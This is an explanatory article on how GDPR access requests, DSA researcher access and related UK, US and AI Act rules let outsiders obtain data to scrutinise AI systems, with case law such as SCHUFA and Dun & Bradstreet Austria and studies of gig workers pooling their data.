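# Data access rights as a means of outside scrutiny of AI systems

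## The routes to company data and the questions each can answer

Data access rights are legal entitlements to obtain information that an organisation holds. In the European Union, most of the rights that matter for AI come from two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets individuals obtain data about themselves, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Both laws predate the wide use of chatbots, but these rights can cover records left by the AI systems that companies now use to score workers, rank videos, remove posts and answer questions. People outside a company can use those records to find out how its AI behaves in practice.

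When fraud-detection software suspends a ride-hailing driver's account, the driver may want to know which data led to the suspension and whether a human looked at it. When a platform removes a user's post about a war, she may want to know whether a moderator or software took it down. A researcher studying how a chatbot answers people in distress may want to know how often such conversations happen, what the replies are like after two hours, and whether the company has measured any of this.

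### What test queries leave open

The obvious way to study an AI system from outside is a test-account study, in which researchers query the system or run artificial accounts and record what it returns. The method is well established. Experts at a March 2026 meeting in London, which the Open Data Institute helped convene, counted scraping and "sockpuppet" accounts among four main approaches to platform data.

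This partly helps the chatbot researcher. She can write two hundred messages of the kind a person in crisis might send, and grade the replies. But those are replies to her, and real users may have months of stored history that the chatbot draws on, or a different version of the model. They may also drift into the subject in ways she did not think to imitate. If the chatbot answers five of the messages badly, she cannot tell whether those five resemble one real conversation in a hundred or one in a million. She also cannot learn from the replies what the company knows, such as its own counts of users who show signs of crisis.

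The other two are worse off. The user can post the same text again and see whether it disappears, but that tests the current system rather than last week's decision, and a second removal would look the same whether software or a moderator made it. The driver can't test the software that suspended him, because it works on trip records and location traces that no outsider can feed into it.

Unlike people studying records of real use, testers can change a single detail of the input, such as the user's stated age, and see what difference it makes. Data access is therefore better seen as a complement to testing than as a replacement.

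### The GDPR: a person's own data, alone or pooled

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, and places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. Controllers range from corner shops to multinationals, and include organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there. Each member state has a data protection authority that hears complaints and can impose fines.

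An access request is a person's demand, under Article 15 of the GDPR, for the data an organisation holds on them and for information about how it uses that data. The organisation normally has one month to answer. Article 22 adds safeguards for automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

A ride-hailing company is a data controller, so a driver can ask it for his trip records, his ratings, any fraud score attached to his account and, if software alone made a decision about him, an explanation of how the software works. He receives only his own data, so he cannot use it to check whether the software suspends night-shift drivers more often than others.

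Pooling data from many people gets around part of that limit. In data donation, people obtain their own data from a company and give chosen parts to researchers. They often start from a data export (also called a data download package), a file that the service supplies on request. A few hundred drivers with comparable files can look for patterns that none of them could see alone. Donated exports give the chatbot researcher conversations that real people had, which her test messages could not provide.

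Data donation depends on volunteers and on what the company chooses to include in the file. People willing to hand over their conversations may differ from those who are not, and someone who has been through a crisis has more reason than most to keep the record private. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes current donation as fragmented and largely retrospective, so researchers usually cannot follow events as they happen.

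### The DSA: designated services and systemic risk

The DSA became law in 2022 and regulates online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the older E-commerce Directive, under which a platform could be liable for damage from user content that it did not remove after being notified. The DSA keeps this liability rule and adds duties that apply at all times.

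Some of these duties apply to platforms of any size, including one that directly helps the user with the missing post. When a platform removes or restricts content, it must give the user a statement of reasons, naming the rule it relied on and, where relevant, disclosing whether it used automated tools. Platforms also send these statements to the public DSA Transparency Database, which tracks moderation across the EU in almost real time. The user can therefore learn the stated ground for removing her post and check how often the platform gives that ground elsewhere, but it is harder to find out whether it was the real ground.

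The DSA's strictest duties fall on designated services. The European Commission chooses these from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. They include services of Meta, Google, X and LinkedIn, the Chinese companies TikTok, Temu and Shein, and European ones such as Zalando and Booking.com (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The number reached 28 on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. A designated service's duties include assessing and reducing the risks it creates, paying for independent audits and giving researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

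Everything in this tier turns on systemic risk, the DSA's term for the society-wide risks listed in its Article 34. The list has four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being

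The risk may come from a service's design, including its algorithms, or from how people use it. The DSA gives researchers access to data only to study the listed risks in the EU or the measures a service takes against them. A study of whether a chatbot deepens suicidal thinking easily fits the last group on the list, while a study of how well the same chatbot writes code probably fits none. There is a lot of room for argument between these cases. Seiling and colleagues report criticism that the category is vague and that the companies themselves have a key role in interpreting it. They also point out that the research has to concern the EU but the researcher doesn't have to be based there, so a qualified researcher in Boston or Nairobi can in principle apply.

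Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Public-data access, under paragraph 12, covers data visible on a designated service's interface, such as public posts and their view counts. Vetted access, under paragraph 4, covers internal data and is open only to researchers approved by a national coordinator (formally the Digital Services Coordinator), the regulator that applies the DSA in a member state. The coordinator of the country where the service is established decides whether to approve access. If it does, it sends the service a reasoned request, a formal demand to give the researcher specified data. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of these decisions.

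Before Article 40, researchers depended on access that companies chose to offer and could withdraw. Boutopoulou notes that Twitter, now X, ended its free data interface for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024.

### The routes side by side

The table's entries on Article 40 follow the *FAQs* (2025) that the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission's research centre, publishes for applicants.

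| Route | Who may use it | Against whom | What comes back | Time limit | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access request (Article 15 GDPR) | Anyone whose data a controller holds | Any controller | The person's own data, with information about its use | One month; up to two more for complex or numerous requests | Other people's data, and so any pattern across groups |
| Data donation | Researchers, with participants who agree | Any service whose users can obtain their data | The parts of their data that participants choose to give | The GDPR limit for each participant's request; download tools are often faster | Everyone who does not take part, and whatever the company leaves out of the file |
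| Public-data access (Article 40(12) DSA) | Researchers free of commercial interests who disclose their funding and can protect the data, including those at non-profits | Designated services | Data visible on the interface, in real time where technically possible | "Without undue delay", with no fixed number of days | Private content, internal records, and what the service showed to each user |
| Vetted access (Article 40(4) DSA) | Researchers who meet those conditions, belong to a research institution and commit to publishing their results free of charge | Designated services | Internal data named in the reasoned request, for example recommendation histories | 80 working days for the coordinator to decide, which it can extend; the service's own deadline comes after that | Data that nobody outside knows to ask for, or that the service can show it does not have |

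The column on who must answer matters most for people whom software manages or scores. No ride-hailing company is a designated service, and neither is a typical employer, bank or insurer, so only the GDPR routes in the table apply to their systems, however many people those systems affect. The DSA routes suit questions about patterns across millions of users in recommender systems, content moderation and search, but not questions about a single suspended account.

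The chatbot researcher's options depend on the date. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026, but the extra duties apply only from January 2027. Until then, if she is studying ChatGPT, she relies on donation for real conversations. What she can request after that is disputed. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it both converses and searches the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering only the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see an argument for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. The difference matters in practice because someone can talk to a chatbot about despair for hours without triggering a web search.

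The routes also differ in what a person can do after a refusal. Someone whose access request fails can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. A researcher who fails to get public data can report it to a national coordinator or to the Commission, but the Commission looks for signs that a service is breaking the rule systematically and gives no opinion on single cases. Peers notes that the case law has yet to clarify whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court themselves.

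### The United Kingdom

Rights to one's own data are common outside the EU, but legal rights of access for researchers are much rarer. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein apply the GDPR, Brazil has a comparable law, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. A driver in the UK can therefore make an access request much as a driver in France can, and studies that use donated data can work in both countries.

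Section 125 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added section 154A to the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK's main law on harmful online content. The new section lets the Secretary of State make regulations that require online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. The regulations could set up an application process, let Ofcom (the communications regulator) or another body issue "researcher access notices", and enforce them through inspections and fines. They could not require a service to hand over legally privileged material or to break data protection law. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set of regulations.

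The section has been fully in force since 20 August 2025, but it does not by itself give researchers a right to data. Ofcom wrote in its July 2025 report, *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services*, that the Act allows the government to create a framework for access "if it chooses to do so". The minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said in a written answer of 30 March 2026 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet*, 2026) that the government had not yet published a consultation on the regulations for this framework. Ofcom can already demand information from services for its own supervision, but Smart Data Research UK (2026), a publicly funded data programme, notes that these powers are not designed for independent research.

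An expert taskforce set up by the programme published its final report on 9 September 2026, treating the Act as a foundation for further reforms. The programme's announcement, *Final report* (Gardener, 2026), lists three recommended pathways: clearer legal guidance for researchers who scrape public pages, a more standard form of data donation, and, most ambitiously, a statutory intermediary. This independent organisation would accredit researchers and arrange secure access. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, explains that only the intermediary could provide access to data that is neither public nor available to users themselves, which is roughly what vetted access covers in the EU. It would also take longest, because its governance, funding and technical design are still undecided.

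### The United States

US federal law gives researchers no general right to platform data. The main proposal is the U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), which Senators Coons and Cassidy introduced on 1 December 2025. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, and a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, still lists it as introduced, the first stage. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission would jointly approve research projects, and researchers at US universities and non-profits could then receive privacy-protected datasets. The datasets would exclude direct messages, biometric data and precise locations. Excluding direct messages limits the study of feeds and moderation less than it may seem to, but it could considerably hinder research on harassment.

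Individuals do better in some states. By June 2026, 24 states had consumer privacy laws, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). These laws normally include a right to access one's personal information, and businesses typically have 45 days to respond. In theory, residents of these states can obtain their data and donate it to a study much as Europeans can.

These laws are weaker tools for scrutiny for two reasons. First, most of them do not count people acting as workers or job applicants as consumers, so they tend to exclude the people whom automated management affects. California is the main exception. Second, usually only the state attorney general can enforce them. Mayer Brown's *State Privacy Law Tracker* includes a right to appeal a denial among the rights it compares, but a consumer whose appeal fails can seldom sue. TeachPrivacy's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) notes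 that California allows private lawsuits over data security violations, but this does not help someone whose complaint is that a company sent an incomplete file.

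## What the GDPR lets a person demand about an automated system

The suspended driver can make his access request in a single email. How much information he receives depends on four articles of the GDPR and on recent rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind the courts of every member state.

### Article 15: the data and the logic

Article 15 entitles a person to know whether a controller processes their data. If it does, they can demand a copy of the data and certain facts about its use, including the purposes, the storage period, the source of any data they did not supply, and the recipients. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that people can normally insist on the recipients' names, so a company can't simply answer "advertisers". This matters when one company scores people on behalf of another, because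 the person may know about only one of them.

In another 2023 case, about the credit agency CRIF, the CJEU held that the copy must reproduce all the data faithfully and intelligibly, so a list of the categories held is not enough. The person is entitled to whole documents only where they need them to exercise their rights effectively.

Paragraph 1(h) deals with AI most directly. The controller must disclose whether it makes automated decisions and, "at least in those cases", give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. This duty is certain only for decisions that software makes alone. If a manager looked at the driver's fraud score and then suspended him, the company must still give him the score, but it can argue that it need not explain how the software produced it.

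### Article 20: portable data

Article 20 lets people receive data in a structured, machine-readable format and pass it to another organisation. It is narrower than Article 15 because it covers only data that the person "provided", and only where the controller relies on consent or a contract as its legal basis. Companies often justify fraud detection by their "legitimate interests" instead.

In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include data that a service observes as someone uses it, but not what the company infers from those data. Article 15 does not exclude inferred data.

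| Kind of data | Ride-hailing driver | Chatbot user | Article 15 | Article 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provided by the person | Licence, bank details | Messages, uploaded files | Yes | Yes |
| Observed by the service | Location traces, log-in times | Times of use, device type | Yes | Yes, under the 2017 guidelines |
| Inferred by the controller | Fraud score | Estimated age | Yes | No |

The driver can request passenger complaints under Article 15 because they are data about him, though the company may have to protect the passengers' identities. Article 20 does not cover the complaints because someone else provided them.

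A person who relies on Article 20 alone will miss the inferred data, which are often the most interesting for scrutiny of AI. But Article 15 requires only a "commonly used electronic form", which a long PDF may satisfy even though it is tedious to analyse, so it makes sense to cite both articles. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that the law's current idea of portability serves companies better than their users.

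### Article 22: when software decides alone

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's examples are refusing an online credit application and rejecting a job applicant without human involvement. A suspension that cuts off a driver's income probably qualifies, while a ranked video feed usually would not.

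There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by arguing that a human was involved in the process. Dutch courts have examined that defence in drivers' cases against Uber and Ola. The CJEU considered a different version of it in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA disclosed it and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors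 and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

The CJEU disagreed. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Without this rule, the person might have no right to an explanation from either company, because the agency could say that it decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score worked.

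A requester may struggle to show how strongly the lender relied on the score, since the lender holds most of the evidence. The requester should send access requests to both the lender and the company that produced the score, and ask the lender what else it considered and whether anyone had the authority to depart from the score.

### What explanation a company owes: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

*SCHUFA* did not settle how much a company has to explain. The leading authority on that question is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough.

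CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to tell her nothing more than it already had, which was little more than a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken Article 15. The decision became final, but the agency supplied nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, considered that the agency had done enough.

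CK challenged this before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list consisted of:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. There was good reason for suspicion, because the information CK had received implied very good credit standing, while the assessment the operator used had led to a refusal.

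The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this. In February 2025 the CJEU replied that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced in their case. Even when the system is complex, the controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how.

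Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this test, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU derived this from the purpose of the right, which is to give people the explanation they need to contest the decision. Few people could do that with only an equation. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

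A credit agency might, for example, tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years rather than one. She could then check the agency's date for her move, or argue that moving house has little to do with paying a phone bill. But several such statements can be true at once, and the agency chooses which to give. If her postcode also counted against her, she might never hear about it. A requester should therefore ask for every factor that materially affected the result, and whether each one counted for or against them.

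The ruling also treats access to the data separately from the explanation. CK could use the general right of access to check the accuracy of the data the agency had used in its assessment. If the agency had withheld the profile it actually sent to the operator, the same right covered that too, because data that a controller generates about someone are still personal data. The agency would then have to explain why this profile differed from the result it had given her.

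Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but the company cannot decide that limit itself. It must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and can order full or partial disclosure. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores that the expert wanted. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

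This makes it harder for a company to refuse outright, but getting an answer can take years. The CJEU ruled in CK's case more than five years after the Austrian decision in her favour. It did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum that every requester can demand. A person who doubts an explanation may have to persuade an authority or a court to examine evidence that the person cannot see.

### Article 12: deadlines, fees and refusals

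Article 12 sets the procedure for all these rights. A company that needs longer than the standard month to respond must tell the person so, with reasons, before that month ends. If it refuses the request, it has the same month to explain why and to tell the person how they can challenge the refusal. Failing to reply within a month is therefore a breach in itself, and gives the requester a simple ground for complaint.

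The first copy is free. A company may charge a reasonable fee or refuse only if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and the company has to prove that the request is. It may also ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who made the request.

Some requests fail because the company says it cannot find the person in its records. Open Rights Group's *The right of access in GDPR*, a post from about the time the GDPR took effect, describes how the researchers Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Jef Ausloos asked Apple for recordings made by its voice assistant, Siri. Apple replied that it stored the recordings under separate identifiers and could not retrieve one person's. The researchers met a similar obstacle with Wi-Fi data from the London Underground, which the transport authority had masked cryptographically, even though location traces are distinctive enough to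 identify people.

Such measures protect users if data leak, but they can also allow the company to refuse users' requests for access. Under Article 11, a controller that can show it cannot identify the requester need not grant access, unless the requester supplies information that makes identification possible. It can therefore help to include account names, device identifiers and precise times of use in the request.

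### Using the right for research or a lawsuit

Recital 63, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, describes the right of access as a way for people to be aware of data processing and verify that it is lawful. Companies could argue that the right does not cover requests made for other reasons, such as when the driver wants evidence for an employment claim or a researcher asks volunteers to request their data for a study.

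Open Rights Group thought this argument weak, because Article 15 itself sets no condition about purpose and recitals are not binding, but warned that national courts might disagree. The CJEU largely settled the question in October 2023, in *FT* (C-307/22). A patient who suspected a dentist of malpractice had asked for a copy of the medical records to prepare a claim. The court held that the dentist had to provide a first copy free of charge, even though the patient's purpose had nothing to do with data protection. The case did not concern research, but the reasoning seems to cover it too, since requesters do not have to give a reason for their request.

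The CJEU set the main limit in *Brillen Rottler* in March 2026. A man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of a family-run German optician and made an access request 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he systematically subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a company can refuse even a first request if it is "excessive". The company must show that the person made the request to artificially create the conditions for compensation, rather than to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. Relevant circumstances include whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, how soon the request followed and how they behaved. A public record of the person making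 many requests followed by compensation claims can count as evidence. To win compensation, a person must also prove actual damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was its determining cause.

heise online's *GDPR*, a German news report, presents the ruling as a stronger defence against "data protection trolls". Lawyers have stressed its limits. HSF Kramer, a law firm, notes that intent matters more than the number of requests and that the company must prove it, and the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen expects the threshold to be hard to meet in practice.

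The driver is far from that threshold. He gave the company his data to work, perhaps years before the dispute, and he wants to know why it suspended him. A researcher who opens an account solely to see what an access request returns is a little closer to it, because she volunteered her data and asked for them soon afterwards. But she is not seeking compensation, and a study plan written before she opened the account would help to prove this.

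Open Rights Group argued that a company should consider each request in a coordinated campaign independently, and that batches of requests are common enough not to count as excessive. But it thought companies might object that such a campaign was punitive or an attempt to reverse-engineer a database. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting participants send their own requests, asking only for data the study needs, and avoiding any suggestion that the aim is to burden the company.

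### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would give companies more grounds to refuse requests. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, they could charge for or reject a request when someone "abuses" GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A new recital would require a company to prove the abuse only to a "reasonable level". The proposal would also treat overly broad and undifferentiated requests as excessive.

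The argument for the change is that a request is easy to send but can take a company days to answer, which gives people leverage that has nothing to do with privacy. The proposal's examples are people who try to provoke a refusal so they can demand compensation, and people who offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. The Mondaq commentary calls the practical effect speculative, since a request would still have to be manifestly unfounded or excessive to be refused.

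Opponents worry about the effect on requests unlike these examples. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that companies could refuse, delay or charge for access based on mere claims of abuse. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. The article gives the example of Uber drivers, who have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

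Much depends on what "the protection of their data" means. A driver who requests his trip records to calculate unpaid wages is checking how the company used his data, but he is also preparing a claim for money. Under *FT*, this mixed purpose does not matter. Under the Commission's wording, a company could argue that it does, and the driver would have to complain or sue to find out. Even if he won, he might get the records too late to use them. The objection is therefore strong for workers and researchers. Requests made purely for payment are a real problem, but companies can already rely on *Brillen Rottler* to deal with them.

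The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, partly addressed the critics' objections. A compromise draft of May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would require the company to demonstrate an abusive intention and drops the sentence on overly broad requests. Repeated requests would not automatically be excessive. But the draft's examples of abuse include requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a company facing a lawsuit might try to use that phrase against an opponent who is gathering evidence.

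Some governments wanted to let companies refuse whenever they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive or abusive. The presidency of the Council of the EU argued against this in June in *Omnibus VII (Digital): Presidency note* (2026). It warned that a lower burden of proof would restrict people's rights, depart from recent CJEU case law and lead to more disputes, but it still offered governments the wording as an option.

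In another part of the package, the Commission proposed to narrow the definition of personal data. The GDPR would no longer cover information held by an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person it concerns, so people scrutinising an AI system could not use an access request to obtain that information from the organisation.

The second concerns Article 22. EDRi says the Commission's version would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed a first Council draft without this change, but the recitals of the May draft again allowed companies to automate decisions that a human could make.

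The Council of the EU announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, published the next day, confirms that the governments kept the existing definition of personal data. It does not cover the rules on refusing requests, and the text to check for those is the mandate itself, Council document ST 14756/2026.

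Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The privacy organisation noyb's *Ranking* of the Parliament's members covers more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the package's privacy rules. On 19 November, a coalition was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). As of December 2026, the proposal is therefore not law, and a company that receives an access request must apply the current Article 12, as the CJEU interpreted it in *Brillen Rottler*.

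### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation that covers some decisions that fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions because a human was involved. Article 86 applies to decisions that organisations base on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including many that employers use to manage workers and lenders use to assess credit. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

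Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that software did not make alone. The driver could use it even if a manager approved his suspension, provided that the software counts as high-risk. The organisation that used the system must give the explanation, even if someone else built it. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Article 15 of the GDPR remains the main route for fully automated decisions.

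Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date, but its practical reach is uncertain. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced that Parliament had approved amendments to the Act in June 2026, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* (2026) reports that the EU had adopted them by mid-July. The amendments postpone the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so a requester can argue that it already binds organisations. A company can reply that the right depends on the high-risk classification, which belongs to the postponed chapter. Until a court decides, someone who wants an explanation should cite both Article 86 and Article 15 of the GDPR.

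## Access requests by drivers, couriers and others judged by algorithms

A suspended driver's file may include his fraud score, but he cannot tell from it whether the software flags other drivers for the same reasons or whether the company has left something out. Both questions are easier to answer when many people send the same request to the same company and compare what they receive.

Uber drivers in the UK have made data access requests on a large scale. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips from the files of 258 drivers to find out how pay had changed under a new pricing system. The researchers depended on Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data and had long pressed Uber to answer requests properly.

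### Turning many requests into one dataset

A group has to start with a question it can answer from records about individuals. Trip files can show what a driver earned and how long he waited for work, but they will not contain the pricing formula, because a formula is not data about him. Groups often discover that they chose the wrong question only when the files arrive and contain nothing but results.

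The company's definitions can also distort what researchers measure. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger as work. A UK employment tribunal also counted time spent logged in to the app waiting for a job, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Hourly pay looks almost twice as high under Uber's definition as it does when waiting time is included. Binns and colleagues could test such definitions early because they regularly spent days in Worker Info Exchange's offices and discussed draft charts with 15 drivers.

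How a study recruits drivers affects whether its results apply to drivers in general. Worker Info Exchange's members had signed up for help with their data, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. Binns and colleagues checked for bias by comparing ages. In their sample, 58% were under 40, compared with 52% in a 2019 study based on Uber's own records and 32% of all private-hire drivers in Transport for London's figures. Comparing ages doesn't show whether the drivers in the sample had more grievances than others.

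A request should name the data it seeks. When Uber drivers asked for all their personal data, a Dutch court found this too general and let Uber ask them to specify, according to WageIndicator's case summary *March 2021*. Bowyer, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-GDPR Interaction*, avoided that problem by asking for every kind of data mentioned in each company's privacy policy. Anything missing from a reply is then easy to see. Using the same letter for everyone also makes the replies comparable.

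Participants can send the requests themselves or authorise someone else to do it. The GDPR does not mention delegated access requests, but it does not forbid them, and national law decides what proof of authority is necessary. Worker Info Exchange's members sign an affidavit that lets it make requests and receive replies for them. Asghari, van Biemen and Warnier (2021), in *Amplifying Privacy*, describe a more elaborate procedure, which they tested in the Netherlands in 2018:

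1. The researcher meets each participant for about an hour, explains the risks and asks which organisations probably hold data on them.
2. The participant consents to each organisation separately, signs a delegation form and supplies a secure copy of an identity document.
3. The researcher chooses about ten organisations per participant at most, and the participant can veto any of them.
4. Each participant gets a mailbox on the project's own web domain. The researcher sends a standard letter on the participant's behalf, and the participant can follow the correspondence and take it over at any time.
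5. Once organisations have had enough time to reply, the researcher presents the combined results to the participants at a workshop.

Delegation reduced participants' time to about 20 minutes per request, from an hour or more in earlier studies, while the researcher's time rose from one hour to an hour and a half. Many organisations at first disputed that delegation was lawful or demanded further proof of identity. A few pleaded with participants directly to withdraw, so organisers should warn people that this may happen.

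Organisers also need a log of when each request was sent and what came back, because late and partial replies are common. In one earlier study that Asghari and colleagues review, a third of the organisations that replied did so only after a reminder. Participants also drop out, as in OpenSCHUFA, a German campaign to expose biases in SCHUFA's credit scores, where 30,000 requests led to 4,000 completed and shared responses. A log will show this attrition, but not whether the people who dropped out had different scores from those who stayed.

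The replies are hard to interpret. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, about 35 of them tables from different internal systems. Binns and colleagues worked out what the columns meant from a guide that Uber supplied, drivers' weekly earnings reports and conversations with drivers. A column can keep its name while its meaning changes, which makes some errors hard to catch. Until February 2022, "original fare" was the price the passenger paid, and the commission entries always matched Uber's standard rate. Then the commission entries disappeared, and "original fare" apparently stopped matching what passengers paid. The column returned to its old meaning a year later, leaving a 12-month gap in the data on Uber's share.

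Records can also mislead because of how people create them. Food couriers in western Switzerland reported their own progress by tapping "arrived at restaurant", and some tapped early to improve their average times. A courier's file may therefore show when he tapped the screen rather than when he arrived. A second source of data helps. In *Practical AI Transparency*, for example, Pop Stefanija and Pierson (2020) used platforms' own transparency tools alongside access requests to study how platforms profile people.

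Merging the tables was difficult because Uber's files had no trip number linking payments to trips, so Binns and colleagues matched them by time. Wrong matches can produce false findings. For example, if a driver seems to have received more than the passenger paid, Uber may have lost money on the trip, or the payment may belong to a different one. Comparing a sample of trips with drivers' own records helps show which explanation is right.

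Merging also creates a privacy risk, since the files cover up to a decade of people's working lives. Worker Info Exchange cleaned the raw files in its office, on a dedicated laptop that only a senior employee could use. The researchers received the data with names and email addresses removed and driver numbers scrambled.

Analysts can then compare the same people over time, or different people at the same time. Both comparisons can mislead. Pay may fall because demand fell, and one driver may earn more than another by working busier hours. A comparison may be misleading if the difference shrinks or disappears once the analyst compares similar hours, places or levels of experience.

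### How often requests yield usable data

Habu and Henderson (2023), in *Data subject rights as a research methodology*, reviewed 32 academic studies that used data subject rights to collect data. Researchers used the right of access most often, and most of the studies were about whether organisations complied with those rights. There is therefore more evidence on whether organisations answer requests than on what the answers reveal about their software.

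Most organisations reply to access requests. In their Dutch test, Asghari and colleagues sent requests to 116 organisations on behalf of ten people, and 81% responded. Three earlier studies had reply rates of 74% to 83%. But only 51% of the organisations in the Dutch test complied once the researchers took account of the deadline and the quality of the answer, compared with an average of 33% in the earlier studies. The higher rate may be due to the GDPR, which had just taken effect, or to having a researcher handle the correspondence. Smaller organisations did better on average, contrary to what the researchers expected.

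Bowyer and colleagues looked more closely at what people receive. Ten participants each filed four or five requests, to companies including Google, Facebook and Tesco. The researchers report the outcomes of 40 requests, of which 32 brought at least some data. Ten of these replies referred the participant to a download page, and the participants judged all 32 incomplete.

The gaps were largest for the data most relevant to AI. Companies returned 53% of the kinds of data that participants had supplied themselves, 39% of the kinds inferred about them, and 4% of the information on how the company had used or shared their data, a category that includes explanations of automated decisions. Participants considered the inferred data complete in only 11% of cases. These are the judgments of ten coached volunteers, who may have expected more than the law requires. In 62% of cases, companies also left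 out data that their own privacy policies said they collected, an omission that is harder to attribute to the volunteers' expectations.

During fieldwork in western Switzerland in 2017 and 2018, ten food couriers learned that they could request their data. Six did, and four of them received it and agreed to share it. Some early replies from Uber Eats lacked data points that later ones included, which suggests that a request can be worth repeating.

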